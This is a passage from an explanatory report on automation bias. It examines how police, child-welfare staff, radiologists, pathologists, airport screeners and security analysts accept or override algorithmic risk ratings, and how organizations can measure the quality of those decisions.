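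That figure doesn't show that officers fail to think, because they help complete the form and their own judgement may already have affected the rating. For example, an officer who believes a woman is in danger may interpret an unclear answer in a way that raises the rating. To measure how much the rating influences officers, researchers would have to record each officer's own estimate before the system displayed the rating.

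About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. A one-in-twelve chance of more violence is not negligible in the ordinary sense, so the label could mislead an officer. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

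The 55 deaths among women rated negligible or low don't by themselves show that the ratings are useless, because the number depends on how many women receive those ratings. If 85% of all women assessed were rated negligible or low, the other 15% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman in that smaller group would have been more than four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. Most deaths can therefore occur in the larger, low-rated group even when a system separates high risks from low ones fairly well.

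AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explains that police choose a woman's protection measures according to her level of risk. At the lowest levels, they occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her home. The level also determines how often police meet her again to reassess the danger, so if the first rating is too low, they have fewer chances to find out.

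Outsiders have found the system hard to examine. Eticas offered to audit it from the inside, but that audit never happened, so in 2021 Eticas began an external one with an organization that supports survivors (Eticas, 2024). In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

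The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and staff gave red ones more scrutiny. The UK's independent immigration inspector warned in 2017 that the colour could in effect become the decision. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, while facing a legal challenge.

Checking red-rated cases more closely than green ones can make a rating look accurate when it isn't. Suppose there are 1,000 red and 1,000 green applications, and staff should refuse 50 of each. If close scrutiny catches 80% of the bad applications and a quick look catches 20%, staff will refuse 40 red applications and 10 green ones. The red group will appear four times as risky, although the two groups are equally risky. If the agency uses those refusals to update the tool, the new version will repeat the mistake.

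### Why some officials discount a rating and others accept it

The systems differ in when officials see the rating, what it takes to depart from it, and what depends on it.

| System | When officials see the rating | Departing from it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County families | After forming a first view | The team keeps its own decision | Nothing automatic |
| Allegheny County families | While deciding about the call | A supervisor must approve leaving a flagged family alone | Whether a supervisor is involved |
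| Dane County bail | At the hearing | The judge decides otherwise | Nothing automatic |
| VioGén | After completing the form | The officer overrules the level | Protection and follow-up |

The 95% acceptance rate in Spain can't be compared directly with the results from Colorado. VioGén gives the officer a level to accept or change, whereas a family's score of 12 comes with no recommendation. Staff who ignored such a score would still often seem to agree with it.

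The effort of overriding a score can explain only part of the spread in acceptance rates. Staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval for not investigating a flagged family, yet they left about a third of flagged families uninvestigated. The requirement may have led to some needless investigations, but acceptance was still far below 95%.

Accountability probably affects which way people depart from a score more than how often they do so. If a child dies after a team has ignored a score of 19, the score will be in the record, whereas a team is unlikely to be blamed for investigating a family with a score of 3. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score", and both of the decisions that changed there became more cautious. In Spain, an officer who accepts a low rating can point to it later, while one who raises it commits the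 police to more work. Albright's study of bail decisions found that recommendations can change officials' incentives as well as give them information.

The effect of caseload is harder to assess, because these studies don't compare how officials treat the same score on busy and quiet days. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and read the family's history whatever the score, so they had more grounds for disagreeing with it than an official with two minutes would. Child welfare agencies can investigate only so many families, which also makes it harder to follow every high score, and many high-scoring families have had a recent visit. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

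The most plausible explanation is whether the rating determines who gets a closer look. Child welfare teams examine a case before or alongside its score, so they have evidence that may contradict it. When a low rating reduces later scrutiny, no one may ever see such evidence. No study has tested this explanation by changing only the role of the rating, and VioGén differs from the American tools in many other ways.

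An agency could give a random sample of low-rated cases the scrutiny it normally reserves for high-rated ones, without showing the ratings to the staff doing the checks. If they found many serious cases, the agency would know that its acceptance rate was high partly because staff had not been looking closely at low-rated cases.

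## How clinicians, screeners and security analysts use risk flags

Radiologists, ward staff, baggage screeners and security analysts see many harmless cases for every dangerous one. In experiments, they often miss dangers that the system misses, and in some of these jobs they also dismiss many real alarms. Measuring how often they agree with the system doesn't reveal either problem, because nearly all the cases they agree on are harmless.

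### Breast scans marked as normal

Germany's breast screening programme has provided a large field study of what experts do with a low rating. Two radiologists read every scan, and if either finds it suspicious, a group decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. For each scan, radiologists could choose a viewer with two AI features. One tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal". The other, called the safety net, showed an alert and marked the suspicious area when a radiologist had judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI system rated it highly suspicious.

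Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no label and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. The tag may not have caused this difference, because a scan with nothing suspicious is probably quick to read anyway. The researchers could not time radiologists who worked without the viewer.

After adjustment for who read the scans and how the AI system had rated them, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it. They called back slightly fewer women with the viewer (37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3), though that difference could be due to chance.

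Much of the gain probably came from the safety net. It showed radiologists 2,233 alerts that disagreed with their readings, and they changed their readings after 1,077 of them (48%). These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them.

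The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among scans that the AI system rated normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it. At the rate found without the viewer, the viewer group would have had about 36. The difference is statistically borderline (p is about 0.06), and the figures are not adjusted for radiologists' reading habits. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

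Careless reading doesn't explain the gap very well either. Radiologists with the viewer sent 5.2% of normal-tagged scans for group discussion, compared with 5.1% for those without it, so they were still willing to contradict the tag. The best evidence on missed cancers will be the number that appear between screenings, which takes two to three years to collect.

Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net found far more. Radiologists also gained little for the time they spent reading normal-tagged scans. Reading all 154,891 of them twice, at an average of 39 seconds, would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer found. The other scans took longer to read, at 67 seconds on average, but would require less than two and a half hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged scans, detection would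 still have been 16.7% higher than without the viewer, and radiologists would have called back 15% fewer women.

### When the advice on a scan is wrong

The German study can't show how well radiologists resist wrong advice, because known errors were so rare. Among the scans rated normal, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,800. Experimenters plant far more errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists put 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a scan looks, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

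| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI system was simulated and that the figures don't apply directly to practice. The right and wrong suggestions were also given on different mammograms, so some of the gap may be because those with wrong suggestions were harder to read.

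*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which an AI system's false marks did not sway very experienced readers. When the system marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers, who could examine the false marks and reject them, rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the marks.

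When an AI system misses a cancer, readers have no mark to examine. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases without AI and then with it six weeks later. The readers' median detection rate for the 14 cancers that the AI system missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

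Readers may have relied on the absence of a mark, or they may simply have become less ready to call any scan suspicious the second time. The latter would also explain why they became more accurate on healthy scans that the AI system wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers the AI system had missed.

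Marks seem to affect where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent a second longer on the region with the cancer. They also distinguished cancers from healthy scans better, in about the same time. This narrower focus helps when the mark is in the right place but could hurt when the cancer is somewhere else.

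Experts can also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI system had read first. The odds that they corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI system. They corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI system (19.1% against 13.6%).

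The AI system's mistakes may have been easier to see. Reviewers removed 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless lumps. They also dismissed 13 correct marks. Final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI system read first, because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

### Pathologists against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in an online experiment with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

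The AI estimates reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls above or below that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI system's side of the threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, or 7% of all the estimates.

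The 7% is hard to interpret. Experts could make this mistake only when they had been right and the AI system was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher. But people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes change from a right answer to a wrong one even without advice, and no group made both estimates without advice for comparison.

There were 19 of these reversals in each condition, but they seemed to be worse with the countdown, when the reversed estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so much. The full set of estimates provides better evidence. Experts moved about 54% of the way towards the AI system's figure under time pressure and 48% without it (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory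 comes from a pile of cases rather than a countdown.

### Sepsis alerts that staff ignore

Hospital alerts more often have the opposite problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs treatment within hours, so many hospitals run software that scores every patient's risk and alerts staff when the score is high. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used model made by the medical records company Epic. The 2023 figure comes from a study by Edelson and colleagues.

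Staff had some reason to ignore the alerts. According to Mirugwe, the model missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. Its success rate at picking out high-risk patients also fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Many alerts may therefore have been for patients whose doctors already suspected a problem. A doctor who has started treatment loses nothing by ignoring the alert, so a low acknowledgement rate doesn't show how many patients went untreated.

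Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting repeats for the same patient for some hours. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* estimates that muting for eight hours would remove a large share of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

Muting alerts after a false alarm can also delay a real warning. If a patient sets off a false alarm two hours after admission, the hospital mutes further alerts for eight hours, and sepsis begins at hour six, staff will see no warning until hour ten. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, simulated muting reduced the model's ability to tell septic patients from others to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so muting tended to block alerts for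 the patients who needed them. A hospital could instead allow a repeat alert when the patient's score has risen well above the level that triggered the first one.

Alerts can still improve care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. Mirugwe also cites better survival with TREWS, a system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. The TREWS study didn't assign patients at random, and TREWS differs from the Epic model in many ways, so the staff's involvement in the design may not explain the better survival.

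### Bomb alarms cleared on the screen

A response rate such as 13% would be more useful if it were split between real and false alarms. An experiment on airport security measured both. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 98 professional screeners on X-ray images of cabin baggage. Some worked without help, and the others had an explosives detector that drew a red frame around anything suspicious. It framed 12 of the 16 bombs, all hidden inside electronic devices, and raised 34 false alarms in 384 images. Screeners had up to 15 seconds to pass or reject each image.

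| | Electronics in a separate tray | Electronics left in the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms cleared on screen | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms cleared on screen | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when there was no alarm | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found | 54% | 39% |

The last row follows from the first and third. The screeners could partly tell real alarms from false ones, since they cleared far more of the false ones. They still did much worse than the detector, which found 75% of the bombs. When electronics were in a separate tray, they found more bombs with the detector than without it, but detection fell again when electronics stayed in the bag.

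The same screeners relied on the detector too little when it gave an alarm and too much when it didn't. Both problems got worse when the image was harder to read, which suggests that screeners could not see enough to judge whether the detector was right. Their answers to a trust questionnaire didn't significantly predict either behaviour.

Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive. They didn't try this policy, but the reasoning is sound. Bags that screeners reject go to the same search, so letting screeners clear alarms on the screen can only reduce the number of bombs that reach it. If the search found every bomb, and screeners treated bags without alarms as before, the checkpoint would find about 85% of bombs when electronics are in trays and 80% when they are left in bags.

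The detector gives a false alarm for about 90 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Screeners who clear alarms on the screen send only 7 to 12 of those 90 to be searched. Searching all 90 would add about four hours of work per 1,000 bags, at three minutes a search. Searchers who open hundreds of harmless bags might also grow careless, so an airport would have to test them as well.

### Security analysts and early errors

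Security analysts watch an organization's computers for signs of attack and decide which alerts to investigate. Many now have an AI system that scores the alerts first. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people working with such a system in a simulation, where it was sometimes misleading. Not all the participants were professional analysts.

In the two main patterns, some participants accepted recommendations faster and with less scrutiny as the session went on, while others kept checking and overriding the system even after it began to perform well. Participants also accepted assertively worded recommendations more readily than cautiously worded ones, whether or not the alert was stronger.

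Malamas and Koutras attribute the persistent overriding to misleading recommendations early in the session. But they also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so all participants met the same errors and could differ only in whether they noticed them or how they reacted. An early error can help if it keeps people checking, as it did in the life-support experiment, but continuing to override does harm whenever the advice is right.

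A team with both kinds of analyst could have a perfectly ordinary average acceptance rate.

### Four measures to monitor

An organization can monitor a display in service with four measures, each calculated separately for every risk band.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Decision log | Operators have changed how they treat the band, or the cases have changed |
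| Median time per case | Screen log | Operators are looking less closely, or the cases have become easier |
| Catch rate on known errors | Planted cases and errors discovered later | Operators have become better or worse at finding the system's mistakes |
| Share of overrides that proved right | Follow-up of overridden cases | Operators are choosing better or worse moments to disagree |

The software can collect the first two measures automatically, but neither shows whether decisions are good. Sixteen seconds may be plenty for a normal scan, but a fall to 8 seconds with no change in the mix of scans is a reason to check the catch rate.

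Airports already have a way to measure that rate. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags, and inspectors send dummy weapons through screening. Huegli and colleagues report that together these raise the share of bags with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4%. To test how screeners use a risk flag, airports must plant some items that the detector catches and some that it misses. Otherwise the test measures only how well screeners read X-rays.

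Errors discovered later are more realistic but take longer to appear. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports on 18 cancers in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, which doctors found a median of 239 days after a scan had been read as clear. The AI tool had given 8 of the scans a low score, 9 an intermediate score and 1 an elevated score, and it had marked the right place in 3. Urging radiologists to heed the tool would not have helped with the other 15, because it had not marked the right place. If it had marked most of the cancers correctly, the hospital would need to find out why radiologists dismissed the marks.

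Overrides need follow-up too. In the German study, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until later screenings. The share of overrides that prove right can also fall because the system has improved and leaves fewer mistakes to correct. A manager should therefore look at that share alongside the catch rate on planted cases, which doesn't depend on how often the system is wrong.

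### A steady acceptance rate with a falling catch rate

Suppose an AI system rates 10,000 alerts a month as low-risk and recommends that a security team close them, but 50 are real attacks. The team also plants 100 old attacks that the system had wrongly recommended closing, disguised with new names and dates. The acceptance rate excludes the planted cases.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 9,700 (97.0%) | 9,720 (97.2%) |
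| Overrides that found a real attack | 40 of 300 (13%) | 20 of 280 (7%) |
| Planted attacks caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Real attacks closed by mistake | 10 | 30 |

The analysts' catch rate has halved and three times as many attacks get through, but the acceptance rate has changed by only 0.2 points. Even if the analysts had missed all 50 attacks, it would have reached only 97.4%. The rarer the threats are, the less the acceptance rate changes when analysts miss them.

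In June, the manager can't see the last row of the table, because the team has closed those alerts and doesn't yet know they were attacks. The planted cases give the first clear warning. A fall from 80 to 40 in 100 is far too large to be chance, but a fall from 8 to 4 in 10 could easily be, so a small team may have to add up several months before it can draw a conclusion.

The manager's next step is to check whether the analysts opened the underlying records for the 60 planted attacks they missed. If they mostly didn't, they may have too many alerts to check, and the team could let software close the safest ones and have someone review a random sample. If they opened the records and still closed the alerts, more time may not help. The records may not show the signs of an attack clearly enough, or the analysts may be opening them out of habit. Watching a few analysts work through the missed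 cases should show which.
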